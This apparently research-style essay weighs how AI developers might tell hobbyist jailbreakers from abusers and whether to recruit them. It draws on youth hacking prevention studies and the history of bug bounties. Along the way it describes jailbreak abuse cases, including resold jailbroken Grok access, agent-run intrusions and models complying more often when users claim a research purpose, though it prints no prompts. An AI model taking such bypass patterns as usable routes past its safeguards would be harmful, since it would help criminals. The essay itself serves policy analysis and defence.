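Nearly everyone who tries to get past a refusal is harmless, so even a good test for abusers would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 10,000 people jailbreak a model in a month and ten of them are criminals. A test that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 109 people, about 100 of them innocent. These numbers are invented, but the real proportion of criminals could easily be lower.

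Stolen credentials are probably the best single signal, because a hobbyist seldom has a reason to use them. They also appear in many of the cases, including Storm-2139 and the hacktivist in Anthropic's report. But the theft is hard to notice. The hacktivist rotated among stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic, and a developer that closed those accounts would punish the victims. A hobbyist might also buy cheap access from a reseller without knowing the key was stolen. And a developer relying on this signal would miss Boko Haram, whose specialist units managed their own accounts and paid subscriptions.

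The target can also help a developer tell hobbyists from abusers. A hobbyist usually wants a forbidden answer, while bandcampro's agent was running a real clinic's computers. But professional penetration testers also attack real companies' systems, with permission. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos says that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support such people. A developer that blocks every attack on a real system will block these professionals. If it instead accepts any user's claim to have permission, it will let in criminals who lie. It could ask for proof, though that would take time. Biology requests often have no visible target.

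Selling jailbroken access is a strong sign of abuse. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot with five price tiers that its operators market to cybercriminals as having no safeguards. Security researchers at ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. However, the developer may have to look outside its own platform to find such sales, and people who jailbreak a model for their own crimes don't sell access. Payment is weak evidence of abuse, because legitimate red teamers also earn money from jailbreaking. Earning bounties doesn't prove good faith either. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

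Volume of use is easy to measure but a poor guide to intent. Bandcampro worked with Gemini in more than 200 sessions over about a month, which a devoted hobbyist might match. A volume limit would flag FAR.AI's automated safety tests long before it flagged him, and it would miss a terrorist who needed to ask only one question. Volume is more useful for finding large commercial operations, such as a network of fake accounts that, at its peak, sent Claude nearly 3 million requests in a day to help train a rival model.

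How someone uses the output matters most, and it is often the hardest thing for a developer to see. When an agent carries out an attack, the developer can sometimes watch it happen. When a model gives written advice, the developer usually can't see how it is used once the user copies it. Outside evidence can help. For example, OpenAI linked some accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel (*Russian-speaking malware tooling*, 2025). Posting alone would be a bad signal, though, because hobbyists often post screenshots, and it would miss abusers who keep quiet.

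Two other signals, a user's stated purpose and technical sophistication, are unreliable. A stated purpose is easy to fake. In the Tech Against Terrorism test, models complied with 17% of requests that came with an explicitly harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. Anthropic says technical sophistication no longer indicates who is behind a cyber operation, because AI lets a lone attacker do what once took a skilled team. An elaborate jailbreak may even be more typical of a hobbyist, since the criminals in the Cisco Talos logs put little effort into theirs.

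Combining signals would reduce the errors. An account that uses a stolen key to run commands on a clinic's computers is very unlikely to have an innocent explanation. A jailbreak from someone's own account, with no victim and nothing for sale, is much more likely to come from a hobbyist. A developer could watch that account more closely or ask what the user is doing before considering a ban.

In advanced biology, even a combination of signals may not be enough to tell hobbyists from abusers. Anthropic concluded from its cases that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users. A developer that follows this approach would check people's identity and credentials before giving them access, so a hobbyist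 without credentials would be refused even if their motives were harmless.

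## Do young hackers turn to lawful work when they are offered it?

Since at least 2014, police in the UK have visited people on the edge of computer crime, warned them and told them how to use their skills legally. They also invite some of them to workshops where the security industry describes available training and jobs. Police have caught very few of these people hacking again. But many young hackers stop without any help, and nobody has shown that an offer of lawful work makes more of them stop.

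### How young people get into computer crime

The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) was an early attempt to explain why British teenagers were taking up hacking. The agency, which leads the UK's work against organized crime, used interviews with offenders, its own intelligence and academic research. According to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*, many of the young people started on websites about cheating in video games or forums about modifying them. Few were trying to make money. They liked solving difficult problems, wanted to prove themselves to their peers, and tended to see hacking as a victimless crime. The average age of those interviewed and arrested was 17, compared with 37 for the agency's drug cases.

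Status mattered even to some hackers who ended up in prison. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* quotes one of them, Subject 7, on his hacking: "it made me popular, I enjoyed the feeling".

The agency admits that it had only a "relatively small number" of interviews. The interviewees had also been arrested or cautioned by police, so they may not be typical of young hackers who never got caught.

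Five years later, the National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found much the same path. Often an opponent knocks a player offline mid-game with a booter, a service that floods a target with internet traffic for a small fee. The player looks up how it was done, usually on a video site, and tries it on someone else for revenge or to win. Gaming forums then lead some players to hacking forums, where they can learn from more experienced people and earn their respect. Most don't go on to more serious computer crime; of 67 young people whose booter attacks the agency looked into, eight did.

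It is less clear how many young hackers know they are breaking the law. The 2022 assessment variously says that "some", "most" and "a minority" of gamers who use booters don't realize it is a crime. *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 23 people whom British police had contacted about hacking. Fourteen said they had already thought that taking down an online service was always illegal, and another six had thought it sometimes was. Ignorance of the law therefore probably explains some of the offending but not most of it.

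The same survey supports the agency's account of motives. Thirteen people said they had done it for fun and 12 for the challenge, while only two wanted money. Hobbyist jailbreakers give similar reasons, so the results of these police programs might be relevant to AI developers.

### Many hackers stop by themselves

These programs are easier to judge if we know what young hackers do when nobody intervenes. The best evidence comes from NSCR's *Offending patterns of hackers in website defacements* (2021). NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, followed 66,553 hackers who replaced the content of other people's websites and reported their successes to a public archive. They reported 2.7 million attacks between January 2010 and March 2017.

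Most of these hackers made one or a few attacks within a limited period. A persistent 2.9% made 68.5% of the attacks and were more likely than the others to say they wanted to be the best. The archive identified people by names they chose, so a hacker who changed names would look like one who had stopped. Even so, a program that took in hackers like these at random would have a high success rate if it did nothing. It could also fail with nearly everyone who did serious damage and still look good on average.

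### What happened to people referred to Cyber Prevent

The largest study of what happens after an intervention is *Cyber Prevent* (2026), the National Crime Agency's analysis of its own program of the same name. Police officers, schools and others refer people, mostly teenagers, to the program. An officer assesses what is drawing the person toward crime and makes an individual plan, which may include mentoring, courses, competitions or help finding a job.

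In September 2025, the agency checked police records for everyone referred between December 2017 and April 2025. Of the 1,041 people left after it removed duplicates and doubtful matches, six (0.58%) had a proven new offense under the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main law against hacking. The table shows how many had a proven new offense of any kind, next to the national one-year reoffending rates the agency used as benchmarks.

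| Group | People | Had a new offense | National rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 842 | 127 (15.1%) | 32.9% |
| Adults | 199 | 17 (8.5%) | 25.8% |
| Everyone | 1,041 | 144 (13.8%) | 29.4% |

The participants' rates are less than half the national ones, but the two groups are very different. The national rates describe people who have already been through the justice system. Cyber Prevent also takes people who have only shown signs of getting involved in hacking, and the agency wrote in its 2017 report that it considered many young hackers unlikely to commit crimes such as theft or fraud. The participants might have had a low rate even without the program.

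There is no national reoffending rate for computer crime, so the agency used a long-running British survey in which 1.14% of teenagers reported persistent online offending between the ages of 14 and 17. This is about twice the rate among Cyber Prevent's participants. However, the survey counted what teenagers admitted to, while the agency counted only what the police had proved, and it acknowledges that police may miss a lot of computer crime. The participants' rate is also imprecise because it is based on only six cases. The agency's margin of error runs from 0.3% to 1.3%, which includes the survey's figure.

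Another difficulty is that the agency could follow its earliest participants for almost eight years and its latest for about five months, whereas the national rates cover one year. The agency argues that this makes its results conservative, because people had more time to offend. That is true of the older cases, but the most recent participants had less than a year. The combined benchmark is also a simple average of the juvenile and adult rates, although four fifths of the participants were juveniles. Weighting it correctly would raise it to about 31.5%, which would make the program look slightly better.

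Even with better benchmarks, the agency could not show whether Cyber Prevent works, because it had no comparison group. If 14% of the same people would have committed another offense without police intervention, the program would have achieved nothing and the figures would be the same. The agency says it makes no causal claims, yet it calls the gap "a lower-bound indication of effectiveness", which is a causal claim. It was also evaluating its own program, and for some of the early referrals it had to assume that officers had provided the help they were asked to give.

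The differences among the participants may be more useful to an AI developer than the overall rate. Of the 15 people with an earlier fraud offense, 40% offended again, compared with 13% of everyone else. The group is small, and the new offenses could be of any kind. But the difference fits the program staff's existing belief that people who hack for money need a different approach from people who hack out of curiosity.

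### Warnings, workshops and advertisements

Bada and colleagues studied whether offering training and career advice adds anything to a warning. They compared people who had attended one of the agency's workshops with people who had received only a visit or a letter telling them to stop. The workshops last a full day and cover the law, the harm hacking does, and ways to get training and work. Young participants must bring a parent or carer.

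The researchers invited 182 people and got usable answers from only 23, of whom 12 had attended a workshop. Both groups reported much less offending afterward, and 14 of the 20 people who answered the relevant questions said they had stopped completely. Three of the other six had attended a workshop. The researchers also scored each person on how often they did any of 14 harmful activities. The average fell to almost the same level in both groups, from 10.8 to 0.5 for the workshop group and from 2.6 to 0.6 for the others.

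These results don't show that the workshops were useless. The workshop group started with a higher average, which could mean that it contained harder cases, although one very active participant accounts for much of the difference. Ten of the 12 workshop participants had also had a police visit, so the comparison is mostly between a warning with a workshop and a warning alone. With so few people, the survey could have detected only a very large difference. People still committing crimes also had good reason to skip the survey or answer it dishonestly.

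When the researchers asked people why they had stopped, some mentioned the police or said they now understood the harm they were doing. Others had lost interest. One wrote "Grew up...", and another had given up years before the police arrived.

The survey also contains some of the little direct evidence on whether young hackers take up lawful work. Of the 12 workshop participants who replied, one had started an apprenticeship and one had found a full-time job through the companies or resources on offer. Two had entered hacking competitions and one had taken online training. That is a respectable result, but participants who had done well may have been more willing to reply. Bada and colleagues recommended a randomized trial comparing workshops with warnings alone, but the agency's analysis two and a half years later still had no control group.

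The evidence for a much simpler intervention is somewhat better. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google advertisements telling young people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, studied this campaign along with arrests, court cases and website closures. It used five years of data from decoy computers that recorded attacks, and the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers.

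Highly publicized court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, while a larger FBI operation in December 2018 cut them by a third for at least ten weeks. A later study, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS‐attacks*, quotes Collier and colleagues as finding "a clear and lasting reduction" after the advertising campaign.

Announcing the research, the University of Cambridge (2019) compared the advertisements to "a little tap on the shoulder" at the moment someone becomes curious. It said they seemed to greatly reduce the number of new people getting involved but might not work on people already involved. The decoy computers recorded victims rather than attackers, so researchers can't tell from them who changed their mind. Still, the advertisements seem to have achieved more than the prosecutions did, without offering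 anyone a job.

### Two Dutch programs for young hackers

Hack_Right, a Dutch program, comes closer to what an AI developer might offer because it puts young hackers in contact with companies. Police and prosecutors created it for people who have committed a first computer crime. CyberScoop's *Teenage hackers are offered a second chance under European experiment* gives the age range as 12 to 23. Participants spend time at an organization, often a security company, where they learn about ethical hacking, complete technical assignments and reflect on what they did. They can do this instead of an ordinary punishment or in addition to one.

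Researchers evaluated the first 14 pilots through 28 interviews with the program's developers, the officials who referred people to it, the staff who ran it and the participants. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* reports that the program's content varied between participants. The staff were generally satisfied, but the participants tended to be more critical, which is a reason to be careful with AI developers' own accounts of how well they treat outside testers.

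The researchers examined whether the plan for Hack_Right made sense and whether staff carried it out as intended, and found room for improvement on both counts. They did not measure whether the program reduced reoffending. *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (2023), the journal article that followed, says that there were still no effective interventions to stop this type of offender from reoffending, and that the evidence linking particular risk factors to computer crime was weak. This makes it hard to know what such a program should try to change.

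The Dutch police also run a one-day program for people aged 12 to 25 who are good with computers and inclined to test limits online. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Keeping Young ICT Talent on the Right Path* describes its aim as guiding them toward a legal future. Participants hear from police officers, an ethical hacker, and people who work in cybersecurity and the games industry. To be invited, they have to pass a technical test, which they usually hear about from a guest lesson at school or on social media. The invitation emphasizes their talent and deliberately doesn't mention crime. The evaluation leaves out the program's name so that teenagers who search for it won't find out what it is for.

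Andriessen, van Leuken and van ’t Hoff-de Goede (2024), in *Jong ICT-talent op het rechte pad houden*, evaluated three editions of this program. They observed the events, conducted 11 interviews and collected 129 questionnaires, 63 of them from young participants. Like the Hack_Right researchers, they evaluated the program's plan and delivery rather than its effect on crime. They found the goals too vague to measure and warned that the speakers, mostly police officers and computer professionals, were expected to manage difficult group dynamics without training in working with young people.

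Their most relevant concern for AI developers is that police involvement may put off the people the program most wants to reach. Someone who is already breaking the law has an obvious reason to avoid a police-run event. A developer that bans jailbreakers and also invites them to report flaws could have the same problem.

### The Halt experiment

All of these programs assume that a constructive response will at least do no harm. The strongest evidence against that assumption comes from Halt, a Dutch program for young people who have committed minor offenses such as vandalism, shoplifting or misusing fireworks. Instead of being prosecuted, they do up to 20 hours of community work and learning assignments, with an average of eight hours of work and four of learning. They also apologize to their victims and may pay for the damage.

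In 2003 and 2004, the Dutch Ministry of Justice had researchers randomly assign 944 young people to either Halt or a control group. The control group had been caught by the police and had visited a Halt office with their parents, but then went home without punishment. Both groups had to return six months later to fill in a questionnaire before they were free from prosecution.

The first evaluation found no significant difference in reoffending overall. *The effects of a restorative justice programme (Halt) on educational outcomes* (Vooren, Rud and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the experiment using official records for the 815 people who could be traced. After adjusting for background, it found that people assigned to Halt were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to be involved in crime one year later, though this difference was only marginally significant.

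About a fifth of the people assigned to Halt dropped out, however, which would dilute any effect of the program. Vooren and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on those who took part. Assignment raised the chance of taking part by about 81 percentage points, and dividing the 5.4-point effect of assignment by 0.81 gives an effect of 6.7 points. Among people who did not take part, 17.1% reoffended, so Halt seems to have increased reoffending by about two fifths.

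That estimate is very uncertain. It is barely statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points. Vooren and colleagues suggest that a mild punishment may leave people feeling that they have made up for what they did, but they did not test this explanation. Another randomized trial, described in *The Effectiveness of the Dutch Juvenile Diversion Program Halt*, should show whether the original result can be replicated.

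Halt also differs from what a young hacker might be offered, because its participants cleaned and did repairs, and nobody trained them in something they already loved doing or introduced them to an employer. Since the control group went unpunished, the experiment can't show whether Halt is better or worse than prosecution. It does suggest that being caught and let go can work at least as well as a program. Bada and colleagues found the same when they compared warnings with workshops. A developer should therefore not assume that an elaborate program for jailbreakers will do better than a polite message.

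### Famous reformed hackers

People who favor recruiting hackers often point to someone who broke the law when young and later became a respected security expert. These stories show that such a change is possible, but not how common it is. Relying on them risks survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by its successful members because the others are harder to see.

Suppose ten out of 1,000 teenage hackers become well-known security experts and give talks and interviews about how a job offer turned their lives around. Their audience would hear the same ten stories whether the other 990 found ordinary jobs, lost interest or went to prison. It also wouldn't learn how many of the others turned down a similar offer, or accepted one and carried on hacking.

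In 2018, a US court sentenced three men in their early twenties for creating and using Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. A Mirai network had earlier caused outages at Twitter, Netflix and other popular sites. As Collier and colleagues recount, the men were given probation and community service and ordered to pay $127,000, a light sentence by American standards. They had helped investigators identify other suspects and helped companies deal with attacks. The case shows that skilled hackers can be useful to defenders, but the men's reform is hard to interpret because they had a strong reason to cooperate while awaiting sentencing.

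Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking contests, offers contestants a route to paid work, but those who get that far are among the most successful. Their careers are weak evidence of what an ordinary hobbyist would do if invited to work as a tester.

### What applies to AI jailbreakers

Hobbyist jailbreakers probably resemble the website hackers most in their pattern of activity. Most of the hackers made only a few attacks, and most of the accounts in Shen and colleagues' collection shared only one jailbreak. Many hobbyist jailbreakers will presumably lose interest whatever a developer does, so if a developer contacts 100 of them and 90 have stopped a year later, it can't attribute all 90 cases to the contact.

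The advertising result may apply to jailbreakers too. A developer can see when someone first attempts a jailbreak, and could show a short message explaining the rules and where to report a flaw. This would cost very little. But the British advertisements warned people about a crime, and a jailbreaker who risks only losing an account might not be worried. Many jailbreakers already know they are breaking the rules, and some enjoy doing so.

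Age is a major difference between the people in Cyber Prevent and committed jailbreakers. Most people in Cyber Prevent were under 18, and crime tends to fall as teenagers grow up. The committed jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed included professors and software engineers, who are unlikely to grow out of jailbreaking in the same way. Many of them already work in the computer industry, so an apprenticeship that might change a teenager's life would be of little use to them.

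Most jailbreakers have also committed no crime, so a program has no offending to reduce. Treating them like offenders might even backfire. Bada and colleagues list several ways crime prevention programs have been thought to increase crime, including by giving people a criminal label or something to boast about. That research concerns offline crime, but a jailbreaker could plausibly boast about a ban by posting a screenshot of it.

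The police also have a different goal from AI developers. Through Cyber Prevent, they want people to stop hacking, while a developer that recruits a jailbreaker wants that person to keep attacking its models and report what they find. Even conclusive evidence that young hackers stop after a warning would not show that jailbreakers would start reporting flaws. To find out, a developer would need to know how many of the people it invited reported a flaw, how many of the reports were useful and how many people kept posting jailbreaks publicly.

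No study has followed jailbreakers over time to learn whether they take lawful work when it is offered. Shen and colleagues tracked accounts for about a year but could not tell whether someone who stopped posting had lost interest, moved to a private group or taken a job. Developers are in a better position to find out, because they could randomly send some jailbreakers a warning and others an invitation to report flaws, then compare what the two groups did next.

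The closest precedent may be Dutch volunteer hackers, who never needed diverting from crime. According to *From Criminal to Crucial Participation*, they have been finding and disclosing flaws in computer systems since the 1980s. The authorities at first treated them as criminals, but they now play a crucial part in the country's cybersecurity. This is only one case, and because it was successful, it may also reflect survivorship bias. The volunteers were already willing to disclose flaws, and the main change was in how institutions responded to them.

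## How did software and phone makers move from prosecuting hackers to paying them?

For a long time, software companies ignored, thanked or threatened the strangers who found flaws in their products. Most of the large ones began paying them only after 2010, when threats had failed to keep flaws secret and other buyers were offering money for the same information. Phone and console makers followed later, after years of fighting people who wanted to run their own software on devices they owned. Those people are the closest precedent for hobbyist AI jailbreakers.

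### The quarrel over publishing flaws

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. A jury later convicted him of a computer crime. The same month he released the program, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such emergencies. CERT/CC also took reports of software flaws, passed them to the companies responsible, and generally said nothing in public until a fix was ready.

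Many researchers thought this suited the companies too well, because a company could leave a flaw unfixed for months if its customers didn't know about it, and attackers might find it in the meantime. From 1993, researchers posted flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with enough detail for anyone to exploit them. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that customers could protect themselves only if they knew about a flaw, and that companies fixed flaws mainly out of embarrassment. Opponents replied that most customers could do little with the details, while attackers could use them at once. In 2001, after a series of damaging worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

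CERT/CC had already moved toward a compromise in 2000, when it announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the company had fixed it. This is coordinated disclosure with a deadline, and many organizations now have similar policies. The approach helped settle when to publish, but it gave researchers no new reason to spend weeks on somebody else's product, unpaid and at some risk of a lawsuit.

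### Legal threats that backfired

In July 2001, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at DEF CON. He had helped write a program that removed copying restrictions from Adobe's e-books, and Adobe had complained to the authorities. Programmers protested, and within about a week Adobe called for his release. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in exchange for his testimony and tried his employer, but a jury acquitted the company in December 2002. By then, the weakness of Adobe's e-books was known far beyond the audience for his talk.

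Apple had a similar experience with a conference in Vancouver. The conference's founder, Dragos Ruiu, had sent Apple a copy of a planned talk about flaws in its products, and Apple's lawyers sent the speaker a cease-and-desist letter. In Fisher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (2021), an oral history of bug bounties, Ruiu says he was so annoyed that he decided to put a MacBook in a room, invite reporters, and let the first person to hack it keep it. Dino Dai Zovi, a security researcher, found a way in, mainly to show off. The Zero Day Initiative, a business that buys information about security flaws, then paid $10,000 for the details. The contest became known as Pwn2Own and has run since 2007. Some companies began scheduling their security updates just before it, hoping to block the contestants' attacks.

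These cases are famous because the threats failed. A successful threat would have kept the researcher quiet and the case out of the news, so nobody knows how often companies kept flaws secret this way. But a flaw kept secret may also go unfixed. Three Dutch hackers who later helped found HackerOne once found a flaw in each of 100 Silicon Valley companies and tried to report them all, mostly without success.

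### Why companies began to pay

In 1995, Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who found security flaws in a test version of its web browser, Navigator 2.0. Few companies copied it until Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004. According to Fisher, the plan caused an argument inside Mozilla, which relied on volunteers and didn't pay them for other contributions. Lucas Adamski, who worked on security there, pointed out that hackers could already sell flaws on an underground market, while there was no such market for the features volunteers wrote.

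Legitimate businesses such as iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative also bought flaws from independent researchers, reported them to the companies responsible and gave their own customers early warning. This showed researchers that their work had a price. At Ruiu's conference in 2009, Dai Zovi and his colleagues Charlie Miller and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign that read "No More Free Bugs". They noted that company employees earned a salary for the same work, and some people called the three researchers extortionists for saying so.

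Miller had already shown that researchers could leave flaws unreported when nobody pays for them. He brought two attacks on Apple's Safari browser to one Pwn2Own contest, but the rules let him win with only one. He saw little personal benefit in reporting the other to Apple, so he kept it and won with it the next year. Safari's users remained vulnerable in the meantime, and Miller acknowledged that someone else could have found the flaw.

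Google started a bug bounty for its Chrome browser in 2010 and soon extended it to its websites. Chris Evans, who led Chrome security, tried to motivate people with more than money. In Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley*, he says that Google put people who reported flaws in direct contact with its engineers, fixed the flaws quickly, credited people in its release notes and paid bonuses for creative work. It also let them publish their findings. "Money wasn't used to buy silence," Evans says. Some later bounties, however, have required a nondisclosure agreement.

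Facebook's experience suggests why others followed. In 2010 its security team hired professional testers to attack the site every week of the year, and they found about 80 flaws. The team felt confident when it then opened a bounty on a Friday, but by Monday morning it had about 300 confirmed flaws. The bounty showed how much a competent program of hired testing had missed, though not that individual amateurs were better, since the professionals had only a week each and the bounty attracted a crowd.

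Microsoft resisted paying hackers for longer than Google and Facebook did. In 2008, one of its executives said publicly that the company would never pay for flaws while he worked there. Katie Moussouris, who ran Microsoft's programs for outside hackers, explains in Wittes, Moussouris and Patja's *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (2024) that the company was already receiving at least a quarter of a million reports of possible flaws a year for free and worried that paying would bring many more.

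Microsoft took the idea more seriously because Google's rival browser was gaining users. Moussouris also found that Microsoft's way of crediting hackers was delaying their reports. Microsoft credited them only in security bulletins, which it didn't issue for unfinished products, so hackers who wanted credit waited until the test period ended to report flaws. Microsoft then had to repair software that customers were already using. In 2013 it offered a bounty at the start of the test period for a new version of Internet Explorer, and the same people reported the same kinds of flaws much earlier.

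Bounties also made reporting safer. Dai Zovi argued that an unsolicited report could get a researcher sued, whereas a company that published an offer with rules and a price had asked for the work. Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd then took over much of the administration. Casey Ellis founded Bugcrowd after several Australian businesses told him they liked the idea but didn't know whether to trust hackers, or how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. The law changed more slowly. It was 2022 before the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers.

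### Hack the Pentagon

The US Defense Department had more reason than most to treat hackers as adversaries. Alex Romero, who was responsible for security at the department's media agency, recalls in Decipher's *'Drive It Like You Stole It'* that when he first asked its lawyers about a bounty, they called it a "horrible idea". Lisa Wiswell Coe, who managed the eventual program, describes it as mainly a legal way to authorize what would otherwise be a felony. She got around much of the resistance by drafting a memo for the defense secretary to sign.

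The pilot ran in spring 2016 on five public websites that the military's own hackers had already tested. The Department of Defense received the first report 13 minutes after the pilot opened. The 1,410 participants sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid and unique. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that the department fixed all 138. More than 250 people sent at least one report, according to Defense Secretary Ash Carter in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*, so most participants sent none.

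The pilot cost $150,000, or nearly $1,100 for each valid flaw, and about half of that went to the hackers. *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016) quotes Carter as saying that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million, but the department did not hire a firm to test his estimate. The pilot also relied on HackerOne to discard nearly nine out of ten reports.

A few participants went further than the rules allowed. Moussouris, by then at HackerOne, recalls having to persuade some of them not to use credentials they had found to move deeper into the network. They stopped, and nobody sued or arrested them. Enthusiastic outsiders will probably overstep any rules an AI developer sets at first, so its program needs someone who can talk to them before lawyers get involved.

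The pilot also led to a longer-lasting vulnerability disclosure program. The department had no official channel for reporting flaws outside the five sites, so HackerOne offered to add one. The program had received nearly 25,000 reports when Romero spoke to Decipher about five years later. Moussouris thinks the Pentagon did more than any company to spread bounties around the world.

### What bounties cost and what they find

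*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) made the first careful estimate of whether bounties are good value. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Bounty hunters found 28% of the flaws that Google fixed and announced, and 24% of Mozilla's.

These programs each cost about as much as one employee. SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* gives the average cost as $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for a developer on a browser security team. Google paid for 371 flaws in finished versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher found 263. The comparison leaves out the time Google and Mozilla employees spent checking reports, which makes bounties look cheaper than they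 were. It also covers only two famous browsers that many hackers already wanted to attack.

The companies got this bargain partly because most hunters earned very little. Most of those who received a reward received only one, and Finifter and colleagues concluded that hunting did not usually pay as well as a full-time job. Google and Mozilla did each hire at least three of the best hunters.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's private data to study a much wider range of organizations, and also found evidence that bounties are cost-effective. Ng worked for HackerOne, which profits when companies believe this, so their result is less independent than that of Finifter and colleagues.

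Higher rewards seem to improve the quality of the flaws bug hunters find more than the number. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined 957 flaws that 487 people reported to Google in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its least sensitive products unchanged. The table compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July.

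| Flaws reported to Google | Per month before | Per month after |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 | about 50 |
| In the most sensitive products | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| From reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 |

Wang and colleagues calculated the elasticity of the response, which is the percentage change in flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward actually paid. For all flaws it was about 0.2, so doubling rewards would bring only about 20% more flaws. For flaws in the most sensitive products it was about 7. The second figure is very uncertain because it compares about six flaws with about 20, but even the low end of its likely range is above 2. Two other Google programs, whose rewards did not change, showed no significant increase.

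Experienced hunters shifted to the more valuable targets, and a few very productive newcomers joined them. The number of newcomers didn't rise noticeably, and most never found a genuine flaw. Wang and colleagues worked at Google, had only six months of data after the change, and could not fully separate its effect from that of a new cloud bounty launched that October. Still, their result suggests that an AI developer who wants a few serious jailbreaks should offer a large prize for those rather than a moderate one for everything.

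Fixing a flaw is also worth more if an attacker would otherwise have found it. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that separate people had discovered the same flaw 12.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. So most flaws that hunters report may be ones no attacker was about to use, but roughly one in eight is a substantial share when the damage could be large. The true rate is probably higher, since criminals and spies don't publish what they find.

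Moussouris has become more skeptical of bounties since she helped spread them. She says many organizations fix each reported flaw without asking why they keep making the same mistake, a habit she calls "bug bounty Botox". Some small companies use bounties instead of doing their own security work. She thinks a company should find as many flaws as it can by itself and use outsiders to catch the rest. An AI developer could similarly block each reported prompt without improving the safeguard that let it through.

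### What bug hunters value

The most detailed account of hunters' motives is *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, by Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023). They asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their work, then had 159 rate the 54 resulting factors, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons. Participants were overwhelmingly male and mostly under 30.

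Akgul and colleagues turned the ratings into scores that predict how likely a hunter is to rate one factor above another. That probability is the first factor's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Among the benefits of hunting, money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would rate money above learning only 53% of the time (0.191 ÷ 0.361). Enjoyment scored 0.140 and protection from legal action 0.118. Reputation came second to last at 0.048, so a hunter would rate money above it about 80% of the time. Merchandise such as T-shirts came last.

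By contrast, many of the committed jailbreakers who spoke to Inie and colleagues valued public credit. The two groups may want different things, or people may care less about reputation when they can earn money. The survey also reached people who were already hunting for bounties, mostly through their public reports on HackerOne and Bugcrowd. It was unlikely to include anyone who stayed away because they disliked the terms, as Pliny did with Anthropic's challenge.

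Hunters' biggest problem was slow or missing replies, followed by disputes with companies that rated a flaw as less serious than they did. Permission to publish ranked low among their reasons for choosing a program. However, they valued reading other people's published reports, and 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from them. Hunters can therefore do without publication in any one program, but they would lose a valuable way to learn if every program banned it.

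### People who jailbroke phones and consoles

Jailbreaking a phone or game console means removing the maker's limits on what software it can run. Owners did it to install unapproved apps, change how the device looked or play pirated games. Like most people who jailbreak AI models, most of them only wanted to get more out of a product they already used, but their tools relied on flaws that criminals could also exploit.

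In July 2010, the US Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions to digital copyright law, allowed people to jailbreak phones in order to run lawfully obtained software. Apple had opposed the exception, which protected owners from one kind of copyright claim but left Apple free to fix the flaws they used to jailbreak their phones.

Days later, a hacker known as Comex released a new version of JailbreakMe, a website that could jailbreak an iPhone when its owner visited. A malicious website could have used the same flaws to take over visitors' phones, and Apple fixed them within two weeks. When Comex released another version in July 2011, he included a fix for the flaw it used. Until Apple issued its own fix nine days later, a jailbroken phone with Comex's fix was safer from that flaw than an ordinary iPhone. That August, Comex, then 19, announced he was joining Apple as an intern.

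He left about a year later. Apple had gained a gifted hacker for that year, but other people kept jailbreaking iPhones, and a new team released a very popular jailbreak in early 2013. An AI developer that hires one famous jailbreaker should likewise expect others to keep jailbreaking its models.

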